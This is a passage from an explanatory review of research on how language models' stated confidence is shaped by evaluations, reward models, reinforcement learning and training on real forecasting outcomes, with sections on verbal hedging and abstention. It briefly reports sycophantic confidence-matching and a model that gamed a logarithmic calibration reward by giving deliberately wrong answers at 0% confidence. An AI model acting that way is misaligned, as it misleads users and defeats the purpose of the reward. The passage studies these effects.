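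The argument proves that guessing maximises the score on such tests, but not that the tests made models guess. The two models in the table differ in many ways besides their willingness to abstain, and OpenAI acknowledges that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Any influence would have to come through developers choosing training methods that raise their models' scores. This is likely, but neither the paper nor the post checks whether it happens.

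Guessing is also different from overconfidence. Under right-or-wrong grading, a model could give its best guess and add that it is only 10% sure without losing points. Such tests neither reward nor discourage false certainty.

### Reward models that prefer confidence

Training on human preferences can reward false certainty. People compare pairs of answers, and a separate reward model learns to score the preferred answers higher. Those scores are the reward used in training.

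In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models favour answers that express more confidence. They made two copies of the same answer and gave one a random confidence score from 0 to 3 out of 10 and the other a random score from 7 to 10. The reward models consistently rated the more confident copy higher, even when the answer was the rejected one in the original comparison. Since the copies differed only in the confidence score, that score must have caused the preference.

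They then trained versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with ordinary reward models to check whether this bias affects the language model. Accuracy generally improved, but calibration got worse. They repeated the training with reward models adjusted to give higher scores to high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. The resulting models were better calibrated and about as accurate. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Llama's ECE was 6.4 points lower than with ordinary training.

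The new training included prompts that asked the model to state its confidence, so that improvement could have come from practice. To check, Leng and colleagues trained a control model with the same prompts and the ordinary reward model. It was less well calibrated than the model trained with the adjusted reward model, so the reward model's bias was at least part of the cause of the overconfidence.

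It is less clear where the bias comes from. Preference data rarely include explicit confidence scores, so reward models probably didn't learn it from how people rated them. They may have generalised from people's preference for confident writing, but the experiment tested only reward models, not people.

The models were also small and are now old. Later work is consistent with the finding but does not repeat the test. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite the bias as an explanation for overconfidence, but their experiments did not examine reward models. The poor calibration of Nakkiran and colleagues' DPO model is also consistent with the finding, though it could equally come from the concentration of probability on one answer.

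Human feedback can also distort confidence in either direction. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points to sycophancy, in which a model adjusts its confidence to match the user's beliefs. Such a model would be overconfident when the user is wrongly confident and underconfident when the user wrongly disagrees.

### Rewards for correct answers only

Training for reasoning often dispenses with human preferences. The model writes out its reasoning, gives an answer and receives a reward only if an automatic check finds the answer correct. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Some questions lacked one or both of the relevant paragraphs, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They tested its stated confidence on similar questions and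 on six other datasets:

| Model | Accuracy, similar questions | ECE, similar questions | Accuracy, other datasets | ECE, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| After correctness-only training | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |

The paper's abstract says that ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration, but in this experiment it did so only on the other datasets. Calibration improved on questions like those in training, though it was still poor.

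Both results make sense if the trained model gave a confidence of almost 100% every time. A model that always gives 100% has an ECE equal to its error rate, which would be 0.37 on the similar questions and 0.46 on the others, matching the reported figures. Its AUROC would be 0.50, as Damani and colleagues found. The base model's figures imply an average confidence of about 93%. Training apparently made the model more confident on both kinds of question but much more accurate only on the kind it was trained on.

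The increase in stated confidence was a side effect, since the reward did not depend on stated confidence and the researchers asked this model for it only during testing. The experiment doesn't explain why it rose, but it does show that the choice of reward matters. A model trained from the same starting point on the same questions, with a reward that also scored its stated confidence, reached an ECE of 0.03 with almost the same accuracy.

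*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) tracked a newer model, Qwen3-8B, during maths training that rewarded only correctness. The model grew more confident, even in its wrong answers, and its calibration error rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The test set had only 30 problems, all from one year of a US mathematics competition, so the size of that increase is uncertain.

Whether reinforcement learning makes a model overconfident can depend on the reward scheme. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) varied how much a model gained or lost for right and wrong answers at each level of stated confidence. Some schemes made models relatively overconfident, and others made them relatively underconfident.

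### Does longer reasoning help or harm calibration?

Reasoning before answering often improves accuracy. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out first, counts letters reliably. If a model's confidence is already high, better accuracy alone will narrow the gap between its confidence and its accuracy.

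Reasoning can also make a model underconfident. In Nakkiran and colleagues' tests, base models were well calibrated on maths problems when they answered immediately but underconfident when they reasoned first. Suppose 35 of 50 attempts at a problem reach the same answer and the other 15 contain various mistakes. The model's confidence, measured by agreement, is 70%. If the most common answer is right on nearly every such problem, 70% is much too low.

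They argue that log loss can calibrate a model's answers only if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how often it will reach each one. It can't do this on a hard problem because it hasn't worked through the problem yet. Across five sizes of one model, those that could more easily learn to predict their own answers were better calibrated. That result is only a correlation, but an experiment also compared immediate answers with reasoned ones on the same problems. When they reasoned, models with later training were underconfident on school maths and overconfident on competition problems.

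Whether a model appears over- or underconfident also depends on how the user measures its confidence. Once a model has reasoned its way to an answer, the next tokens mostly repeat that conclusion, so their probabilities are high even if the reasoning was weak. Damani and colleagues found this problem in answer probabilities, which had an ECE of 0.36 after training that rewarded only correctness. The P(True) forecasts described earlier had the same problem.

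Reasoning about uncertainty may be more useful for calibration than reasoning about the answer alone. When Damani and colleagues rewarded a model for calibration, it learned to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence as a number, and its calibration improved on unfamiliar tasks too. They suggest this analysis as one possible reason for the improvement, along with two others related to the training process.

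Neither these experiments nor Nel's comparison of models from different companies isolates the effect of reasoning length. A better test would give one model the same questions several times, with a different limit on its reasoning each time.

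## Can models be trained on real outcomes to forecast with calibration?

Researchers have trained several language models on questions about real events, using a proper score as the reward. The models were better calibrated after training, sometimes much better. It is less clear whether this training achieves much more than a simple correction such as Platt scaling, or how well the improvement carries over to unfamiliar kinds of question.

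### Turning old news into training questions

Training on unresolved events means waiting weeks or months for each reward, so developers mostly use past events and hide the outcome. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) choose a past date, and an automated system uses only articles published by then to write a yes-or-no question about something that should be settled later. A separate model uses later news to record the outcome, and the researchers discard any question it can't resolve with high confidence. The model in training receives the question and the earlier articles, but never the later ones.

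One such question asked, as of 3 December 2025, whether Russia and Ukraine would sign a formal ceasefire before 1 March 2026. The model received summaries of ten news articles. Some reported that few disagreements remained, and others reported that Russia had ruled out major concessions.

Leaked outcomes inflate a model's score in a backtest, but in training they can also do lasting harm to its calibration. When the articles given to the model hint at the outcome, confident forecasts earn high rewards, and the model may then be overconfident about events without such hints.

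Errors in the recorded outcomes have the opposite effect. If 5% of outcomes are wrong at random, events that were certain to happen are recorded as Yes only 95% of the time, so a model that has learned perfectly from this record will give them a 95% probability.

### One update

During training, the model forecasts the same event several times, and its reasoning and answer vary between attempts. Each forecast earns a reward, and its advantage is that reward minus the average for all the attempts. The update makes the model more likely to produce the reasoning and answers that had positive advantages, and less likely to produce those that had negative advantages.

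Suppose four attempts give probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, and the event happens. With the negative Brier score as the reward, the average reward is −0.335:

| Forecast | Reward if it happens | Advantage if it happens | Advantage if it doesn't | Average advantage if the true chance is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.01 | +0.325 | −0.475 | +0.005 |
| 0.6 | −0.16 | +0.175 | −0.025 | +0.095 |
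| 0.4 | −0.36 | −0.025 | +0.175 | +0.055 |
| 0.1 | −0.81 | −0.475 | +0.325 | −0.155 |

The update favours 0.9 most, even if the evidence justified only 0.6, and would have favoured 1.0 even more. Because an event either happens or doesn't, the most extreme forecast on the correct side always scores best on a single outcome.

Calibration comes from the average over many events. If a model is trained on many events that each have a 60% chance, a forecast of 0.9 gains when they happen but loses more when they don't, so its average advantage is almost zero. A forecast of 0.6 has the highest average. No two real events are alike, so the model has to generalise from loosely similar ones, which is why these experiments use thousands of questions.

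Using new questions also matters. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) showed the model each question only once, in chronological order, because going through the questions again caused severe overfitting. A repeated question has the same outcome, so it pushes the model's forecast further towards 0% or 100% without adding information about how often such events happen.

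### How rescaling rewards can encourage extreme forecasts

The standard version of this algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This keeps updates similar in size across questions, but it can undo the incentive that a proper score creates.

Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and the model makes two forecasts, 70% and 100%. If the event happens, their rewards are −0.09 and 0, so the 100% forecast has an advantage of +0.045. If it doesn't happen, the rewards are −0.49 and −1, and the 100% forecast has an advantage of −0.255. On average:

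0.7 × 0.045 − 0.3 × 0.255 = −0.045

Training therefore discourages the exaggerated forecast, as it should. With only two forecasts, dividing by the standard deviation turns every advantage into +1 or −1, whatever the size of the error:

0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = +0.4

Now training encourages the 100% forecast, because being slightly better 70% of the time outweighs being much worse 30% of the time. In the group of four above, the division causes no such distortion, because the forecasts are symmetrical around 50% and so the rewards have the same spread whichever way the event turns out.

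In the 2025 experiments, a model trained with the standard algorithm put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% for a model trained without the division. Many of the first model's forecasts were exactly 0 or 1. It gave a probability of 0.000 that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at an event with Emmanuel Macron, although it had described the chance in its reasoning as "extremely low, almost zero". Extreme forecasts are right for some events, so these shares don't measure calibration, but a forecast of exactly 0 for a possible event is clearly a mistake.

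Removing the division made some answers switch between English and Chinese or break down into gibberish, so Turtel and colleagues added penalties for nonsense and for missing explanations. With those penalties and a larger training set, 13.1% of forecasts were extreme, and gibberish became less common.

### Results on market and news questions

Turtel and colleagues started with a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and 10,000 questions from Polymarket. They later added 100,000 generated questions. They tested the models on 1,265 Polymarket questions, all asked after the last training question had resolved:

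| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Trained with modified GRPO | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| Trained with ReMax, seven runs combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

ReMax is a related algorithm that subtracts a learned estimate of the reward instead of the group's average. Both trained models had a lower ECE than o1, a much larger model and one of the strongest at the time. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an ECE of about 0.03 on this many questions, so training removed a good part of the avoidable error. The market was still far more accurate and slightly better calibrated.

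*Future-as-Label* reports larger improvements. Turtel and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, an open model, on 5,120 generated questions, with the logarithmic score as the reward. The test questions were all asked after the last training forecast. They included 500 more generated questions and 293 that people had written for Metaculus:

| Forecaster | Metaculus: Brier score | Metaculus: ECE | Generated: Brier score | Generated: ECE |
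|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| Qwen3-32B, median of seven runs | 0.239 | 0.229 | 0.248 | 0.186 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 | 0.060 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |

The trained model beat an untrained one with seven times as many parameters. Combining seven runs of the untrained model did not improve its calibration, which suggests that its errors were systematic. But the untrained model's Brier scores were barely better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%, so there was a lot of room for improvement.

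In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3 models on questions that call for a short written answer, such as a name, instead of yes or no. They generated their dataset, OpenForesight, from news articles and had to edit many questions that gave away the answer. Their 8-billion-parameter model matched much larger commercial models at forecasting events from May to August 2025. Its calibration also improved on standard benchmarks unrelated to forecasting.

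Models can also be trained on events that are still open. *FutureWorld* (2026) stores a model's forecasts, fills in the rewards once the events resolve and then updates the model. Over successive rounds, three open-source agents became more accurate and better calibrated. Waiting for outcomes avoids leaks, but it delays each round until the events resolve.

### Five rewards compared

All strictly proper scores favour honest forecasts, so in theory developers' choice of score shouldn't matter much. Turtel and colleagues tested this in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* by training GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, five times with the same questions and settings, changing only the reward.

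Besides the logarithmic and Brier scores, they tried the spherical score, which divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(p² + (1 − p)²), where p is the forecast. The other two rewards came from a family of scores that lets the researcher choose which probabilities get the most weight. Beta(2,8) gives the most weight to low probabilities and Beta(8,8) to those near 50%.

The dataset had 8,041 questions based on news from July 2024 to January 2026, with 7,076 for training and 965 for testing. The forecast horizon was 7 to 90 days. The researchers did not divide advantages by the standard deviation. They also left out a common penalty for drifting from the original model, because it would trade off forecast quality against staying close to that model.

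| Reward | Brier score | ECE | AUROC | Average length of answer, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 2,692 |
| None (untrained) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 663 |

Training with each of the five rewards significantly improved the Brier score over the untrained model's, and four of the rewards cut ECE by about half or more. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster could have an ECE of up to about 0.03 by chance on this many questions, so the model trained with the logarithmic reward had little calibration error left.

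The Beta(8,8) reward did little to improve calibration, probably because most forecasts should have been low. Only 28.5% of the test questions resolved Yes. The reward is a proper score, but it gives an error near 50% more than a thousand times the weight of the same error near 10%, so it barely rewarded the model for distinguishing a 5% chance from a 15% one.

The difference between the logarithmic and Brier rewards is less certain. The main comparison used one training run for each reward, and results vary by chance from run to run. When the researchers trained three models with each reward, ECE averaged 0.043 with the logarithmic reward and 0.066 with the Brier reward, but the worst logarithmic run had a higher ECE (0.063) than the best Brier run (0.059). The Brier reward's apparent advantage in AUROC disappeared, with both rewards averaging 0.740.

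The logarithmic score has no lower limit, so the researchers restricted forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%. This weakens the penalty for extreme overconfidence, and that penalty is the main reason to prefer the logarithmic score.

The study covers one model and one kind of question. The researchers used the same training settings for every reward, so a reward that did badly might have done better with settings chosen for it. Answer lengths also differed greatly between the five runs, so the runs used different amounts of computing.

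Three of the five authors work for Lightning Rod Labs, whose proprietary software generated the questions. The other two are academics, one of them Philip Tetlock. The company also led the 2025 study and *Future-as-Label*, and it has a commercial interest in showing that training on this kind of data works. It has published the data and the trained model from *Future-as-Label*, so others can check that result. *FutureWorld* and the work by Chandak and colleagues also suggest that this kind of training works.

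### Rewarding a correct answer and honest confidence together

On a yes-or-no forecast, the probability is the whole answer. On other questions a model has to find an answer and also judge how likely it is to be right. Damani and colleagues designed a reward for both, which they call reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR):

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not, and q is the model's stated confidence. A correct answer at 80% confidence earns 0.96. A wrong answer earns −0.64 at 80% confidence and −0.04 at 20%.

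A model could try to exploit the second term by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating 0% confidence, which is perfectly calibrated. The first term makes this unprofitable. If an answer has a probability p of being right and the model honestly states p, the expected Brier penalty is p(1 − p), so:

expected reward = p − p(1 − p) = p²

This expected reward rises with p, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. With the logarithmic score, the expected reward is instead p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is 0 when p is 0 but −0.19 when p is 0.5. Unless the model has an answer with at least a 65% chance of being right, it gets a higher expected reward by deliberately giving a wrong one.

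Damani and colleagues showed this happening in a guessing game where the model saw a few random draws and had to predict the next one. With the logarithmic version, the model learned to give an invalid answer with 0% confidence nearly every time, so it was perfectly calibrated but got no answers right. With the Brier version, it guessed correctly 34% of the time and had an ECE of 0.02. On ordinary factual questions, the logarithmic version did not lead to invalid answers and was only slightly worse than the Brier version. The problem does not arise in yes-or-no forecasting, because the model can't choose which event it is scored on.

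They compared RLCR with the usual reward for correctness alone, which had left Qwen2.5-7B almost 100% confident in every answer. They also trained a second model of the same size to look at the first model's answers and estimate the chance that each was right. All the models trained on the same questions:

| Source of the confidence | ECE, similar questions | ECE, other datasets | AUROC, similar questions | AUROC, other datasets |
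|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on correctness alone | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The same model, with a second model judging its answers | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

Accuracy was about the same, at 62% to 63% on similar questions and 54% to 56% on the others.

RLCR also has the model write an analysis of its uncertainty before it states its confidence, but most of the benefit came from the reward. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE on similar questions rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the correctness-trained model to write one lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

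The gain varied between models. On questions similar to those used in training, OLMo-2-7B had an ECE of 0.09 after RLCR, compared with 0.38 after correctness-only training. The newer Qwen3-8B had an ECE of 0.23 after RLCR, compared with 0.36, so it remained badly calibrated even on these questions.

### Several answers at once

Some questions have more than one plausible answer, and a doctor or a strategist may want to see the alternatives. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* extends RLCR so that the model gives a list of answers, each with a confidence. The reward is one point for each correct answer on the list, minus the average squared error of the confidences.

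The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to give three answers to medical, factual and programming questions. For the first answer on the list, ECE compares with that of a model trained by RLCR to give only one answer as follows:

| Questions | One answer | Three answers |
|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Facts, with some of the evidence missing | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Programming | 0.53 | 0.37 |

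Calibration got much worse on the factual questions. The model tended to make its three confidences add up to 100%, apparently on the assumption that one of its answers must be right, although the correct answer was among the three less than 30% of the time. Training should have corrected this, since lower confidences would have earned a higher reward, but the model never produced them often enough for training to reinforce them.

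Strategic forecasts could easily have the same problem. An adviser who lists three scenarios with probabilities that add up to 100% has ruled out every other outcome.

On the medical questions, the model that gave a longer list found more of the plausible diagnoses, but its first answer was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the model that gave only one.

### Do the gains carry over to new subjects?

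Calibration gains from training on generated questions carry over in part to human-written ones. The model in *Future-as-Label* trained only on generated questions, yet its expected calibration error (ECE) on human-written Metaculus questions fell from 0.218 to 0.104, still higher than its 0.060 on generated questions. The Metaculus test was smaller, which raises ECE by chance, but a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average only about 0.06 on its 293 questions.

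The five-reward comparison is weaker evidence about transfer because its training and test questions came from the same source. Yes outcomes made up 27.0% of the training questions and 28.5% of the test questions. The trained models gave low probabilities much more often than the untrained model. Part of this difference could come from better judgement about the events, and part from having learned that questions from this source usually resolve No. The same lean towards No would make forecasts too low on FABench, where most questions resolved Yes.

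On unfamiliar datasets, RLCR was better calibrated than the alternatives but still poorly calibrated. Its average ECE of 0.21 means that its stated confidence was typically about 20 points off. Calibration also varied between datasets. On CommonsenseQA, where every model was right about 90% of the time, the model trained on correctness alone looked well calibrated because its usual near-certainty roughly matched its accuracy.

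The choice of training subject can cause other problems. Damani and colleagues trained one model on maths problems after a short course of worked examples. On other subjects, it was the best calibrated of their maths-trained models, but its accuracy was only 44%, compared with 51% for the version without the examples. The model often found the right answer but then wrote an unrelated number in the answer space. Adding one line to the prompt telling it not to do this raised accuracy to 50%.

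Accuracy gained from training on outcomes can carry over to new fields. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained 8-billion-parameter models to predict which of two research ideas would score higher on a benchmark. The best model was right 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. The models trained on language-processing research, but their skill transferred to other areas, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules. The study doesn't test whether calibration transfers, because the models pick a winner without giving a probability.

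The paper's best result came from ordinary supervised training on the correct answers. A version that used reinforcement learning and wrote out its reasoning reached 71.35%. Supervised training can therefore also teach models from outcomes, sometimes with greater accuracy, though reinforcement learning produces explanations that a person can check.

### Is training better than recalibration?

An alternative that takes less compute is to leave the model unchanged and correct its probabilities with Platt scaling. None of these forecasting experiments tested this, but we can estimate roughly how well it could have worked from their published figures.

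The miscalibration part of a Brier score is at least the square of the ECE. For Qwen3-32B on Metaculus questions, that is 0.218², or about 0.047. Perfect recalibration would therefore have lowered its Brier score from 0.247 to about 0.200 or less, and training lowered it to 0.179. Recalibration could in principle have provided at least 70% of the gain from training. For GPT-OSS-120B, the same calculation gives nearly 60%. In practice, recalibration would be fitted to earlier questions and would achieve somewhat less.

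The split into bias, information and noise leads to a similar conclusion. By Turtel and colleagues' estimate, the logarithmic and Brier rewards each lowered GPT-OSS-120B's expected Brier score by about 10%:

| Source of the improvement | Logarithmic reward | Brier reward |
|---|---|---|
| Less bias | 6.1% | 5.8% |
| Less noise | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| More information | 1.3% | 3.7% |

Recalibration and averaging can reduce bias and noise, but neither can make a model better at telling which events will happen, so the gain in information is the best argument for training. The gain is modest, but the Brier reward also had the advantage on information in the repeated runs.

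In Dai and colleagues' tests, Platt scaling reduced Claude Sonnet 4's expected calibration error by about as much as the logarithmic reward reduced GPT-OSS-120B's. The models and questions were different, so this isn't a direct comparison.

Training on outcomes requires far more forecasts than Platt scaling. Each model in the five-reward comparison made about 51,000 forecasts during training (200 updates, each with 32 questions and eight forecasts per question). Platt scaling needs only one forecast for each of perhaps a few hundred past questions. It also works on closed models that users can't retrain.

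RLCR's low ECE on familiar questions is less impressive than it looks, because a simple correction could also achieve it. The model trained on correctness alone was right 63% of the time and reported near-certainty every time. Replacing all of its stated confidences with 63% would have brought its ECE close to zero and its Brier score to 0.63 × 0.37 ≈ 0.23, compared with 0.21 for RLCR. RLCR's advantage is that its confidence distinguishes good answers from bad ones, which no fixed formula could do using a model that always gives the same number.

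Training a second model to judge the answers is a stronger alternative. On maths problems it matched RLCR's ECE of 0.10 and was better at ranking answers, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.67, but it doubles the number of large models that have to run. RLCR is an attractive choice for a developer who already plans to use reinforcement learning, because adding a calibration term to the reward adds little overhead beyond somewhat longer answers.

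Recalibration is the sensible first step for someone who wants forecasts from a finished model. The case for training would be stronger if a trained model beat a recalibrated one on a new source of questions, where Platt scaling has sometimes made forecasts worse. Repeating the experiments on a stronger model would also help, because all the models here started with considerable calibration errors, while GPT-6 Astra may have had almost none to remove on FABench.

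### Models built for calibrated decisions

Some companies now sell or release models trained specifically to return calibrated probabilities. One is Jev, from TypeSafe. A user supplies a text and a set of questions about it, and Jev returns a probability for each possible answer without writing any text. TypeSafe calls its method "reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions" but hasn't published it, according to *Narrow Decision Models* by Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026). They work for Softplan, a software company developing the same type of model.

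Antunes and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning may be unnecessary when a model outputs a probability directly and the correct answer is known. Developers can then calculate exactly how each of the model's parameters affects the score and adjust the parameters to improve it. This leads to the same optimum as sampling several forecasts and reinforcing the better ones, without the random variation that sampling adds. The argument applies less easily to a model that reasons in words first, because its choice of words can't be adjusted smoothly.

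In an independent comparison, swapping the words "yes" and "no" between the descriptions of two answers changed about half of Jev's decisions. A probability that depends on how the answers are labeled can't reliably indicate how likely an event is, even if it looks calibrated on average.

*StartLux-Decision* (2026) describes a family of models with published weights. One version answers immediately, and another decides when a question needs further reasoning. The second version's reasoning was trained partly through reinforcement learning.

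Wang and colleagues included Jev and a 27-billion-parameter StartLux model in FABench, and both did about as well as always answering 50%. This is weak evidence against their training, because they had to answer without search, and the eight general-purpose models were also less accurate without it. Training for calibration can teach a model how far to trust its evidence, but the model still needs evidence about, for example, a central bank's decision next month. Jev accepts any text as background, so a fairer test would give it the articles that one of the search agents found.

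## Can models learn to hedge accurately and admit ignorance?

Training on outcomes can teach a model to make accurate numerical forecasts, but most strategic advice is prose that expresses uncertainty in words such as "likely" or doesn't mention it. Researchers have trained small models to write paragraphs with fairly accurate statements of confidence, and to decline questions they would probably get wrong. Commercial models contain much more knowledge than they did a year ago, but they still don't reliably indicate when a question goes beyond it.

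### Kent and the "serious possibility"

In March 1951, a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that approved the wording, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official asked him a few days later what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members what odds they had in mind when they agreed to the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. No attack came, which was consistent with all of their estimates.

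Kent and a colleague tried to fix the meanings of phrases that express probability. They first listed 11 and gave each its own odds, but the evidence in intelligence work was too poor to support such fine distinctions. Their second table had five levels, from "almost certainly not" (7%, give or take 5 points) to "almost certain" (93%, give or take 6). They reserved "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and banned modifiers such as "serious".

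Some colleagues, whom Kent called "poets", objected that the table gave language a bogus precision. They also pointed out that many readers were poets too and would miss the intended meaning however carefully the writer chose the words. Kent admitted this and gave up on getting an agreed vocabulary. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports a survey that found general agreement on "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement about other expressions.

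### Directive 203

US intelligence agencies now have a common vocabulary. It comes from Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued:

| Terms | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% |
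| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

A reviewer can use these ranges to test the words for calibration, for example by collecting every judgement an agency called "likely" and checking whether between 55% and 80% of them came true.

Probability words still convey less information than numbers. If an analyst believes an event is 80% likely and writes "likely", a reader who assumes the middle of the range will read it as 67.5%. That adds (0.8 − 0.675)² ≈ 0.016 to the expected Brier score, as much as Platt scaling improved the scores of Metaculus' forecasting bots. Averaged over the whole range, the loss is about 0.005. Writing the number next to the word avoids this loss.

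The directive also separates likelihood from confidence, which describes how well supported a judgement is. An analyst might call an event likely based on one interview or on twenty years of records. To prevent confusion, the directive forbids putting a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. It also asks analysts to say what new evidence would change their uncertainty, and not to avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong.

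Limiting a language model to a fixed set of confidence phrases does not make it calibrated. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues had six open models rate their confidence in exam answers in the chat format, expected calibration error (ECE) averaged 0.50 for phrases from "very low" to "very high" and 0.61 for percentages. The researchers chose the numerical value of each phrase, which may account for part of the phrases' error.

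### Rewriting an overconfident paragraph

Suppose an adviser tells a maker of heat pumps: "Polish demand is surging, and the government will extend its subsidy. Our research proves that customers prefer your product. Entering now will make you a market leader." Each claim rests on different evidence, so each needs a different edit:

| Original claim | Evidence | Rewritten claim |
|---|---|---|
| Demand is surging | Sales rose 18% last year after falling 12% the year before | "Sales rose 18% last year, which left them 4% above their level two years earlier." |
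| The government will extend its subsidy | It did so in five of the last seven budgets | "The government will probably extend its subsidy in December's budget (about 70%)." |
| Research proves that customers prefer the product | 58% of 200 installers in Warsaw preferred it | "Of 200 installers we surveyed in Warsaw, 58% preferred your product. We have not surveyed households or other cities." |
| Entering now will make the company a market leader | One of nine earlier foreign entrants reached a 20% share within five years | "You are very unlikely to reach a 20% share within five years (about 10%)." |

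The claim about sales needs no hedge once it matches the figures. The claim about market leadership was the main reason to enter, but the evidence about leadership is a reason for caution.

Confidence labels on individual claims matter more as a report gets longer. If a report makes 20 independent claims and each is 90% likely to be true, two will be false on average, and the chance that all 20 are true is only 12%. A general assurance that the report is reliable doesn't help the reader work out which claims might be false.

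### Scoring a text by its readers' forecasts

A paragraph has no single probability to score, so *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) scores the forecasts people make after reading it. The paper defines a text as linguistically calibrated if it enables readers to make calibrated forecasts about related questions. For example, if doctors read a model's case notes and become 60% sure of their diagnoses, about 60% of those diagnoses should be right. The definition works for any wording because readers turn the words into probabilities, but a text that is calibrated for one audience may not be for another.

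They trained Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023, in two steps:

1. The model wrote many paragraphs on the same topic. A stronger model merged them into one, with confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared. If 90% of the paragraphs named the band Alt-J and 5% named Blur, the summary would be about 90% confident in Alt-J. The small model then trained on these summaries.
2. The model wrote a paragraph on the topic of a trivia question. A second model, playing the reader, used the paragraph to list possible answers and give each a probability. The writer's reward was the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the right answer.

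If the paragraph led the reader to assign the right answer a 60% probability, the reward was ln 0.6 ≈ −0.5. If it confidently supported a wrong answer, leaving the right one at 5%, the reward was about −3.0. The writer therefore did best by being confident when its knowledge was good and hedging among the possible answers when it was not.

Band and colleagues compared this model with one they had trained only for factual accuracy. The new model had much lower ECE and was at least as accurate, with both human and simulated readers. With simulated readers, the gains carried over from trivia to scientific and biomedical questions, and to biographies that the researchers checked claim by claim. The new model's ECE was comparable to GPT-4's, although it had far less knowledge.

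The readers were told to ignore their own knowledge, which real readers would not do. In the biographies, accuracy rose partly because the model made vaguer claims. A hedge can also be wrong. In a sample biography, the model was unsure whether the racing-car designer Rory Byrne came from Ireland or Scotland, but he was born in South Africa.

Later work has attached confidence scores to the claims themselves. *LoVeC* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to improve the confidence estimates a model states in long answers. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) has the model break its answer into separate checkable claims and give each a probability. Training then aligns those probabilities with whether the claims are correct, and the system can leave out claims whose probability is too low. This method scores claims directly, without a simulated reader, but it needs an external source to verify each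 one.

### Learning to decline

A model should sometimes decline to answer. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a model a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and c, between 0 and 1, for declining. Answering has a higher expected reward than declining when the chance of being right is above c, the same threshold rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests.

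Ordinary reinforcement learning often failed to teach this rule. In one experiment, a small program could try to solve a maze or retreat to a safe square that was easy to reach. When c was 0.3 or more, the program soon retreated every time, and when c was 0.1, it almost stopped retreating. A program that rarely solves the maze earns more by retreating, and once it always retreats, it has no successes to learn from. Arora and colleagues therefore maximised a different quantity:

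(1 − c) × ln(chance of success) + c × ln(1 − chance of error)

The logarithm gives rare successes much more weight. Suppose c is 0.4 and a program goes from solving 1% of mazes to 2%, always retreating from the rest. Its expected reward rises by only 0.006, but the new quantity rises by 0.6 × ln 2 ≈ 0.42.
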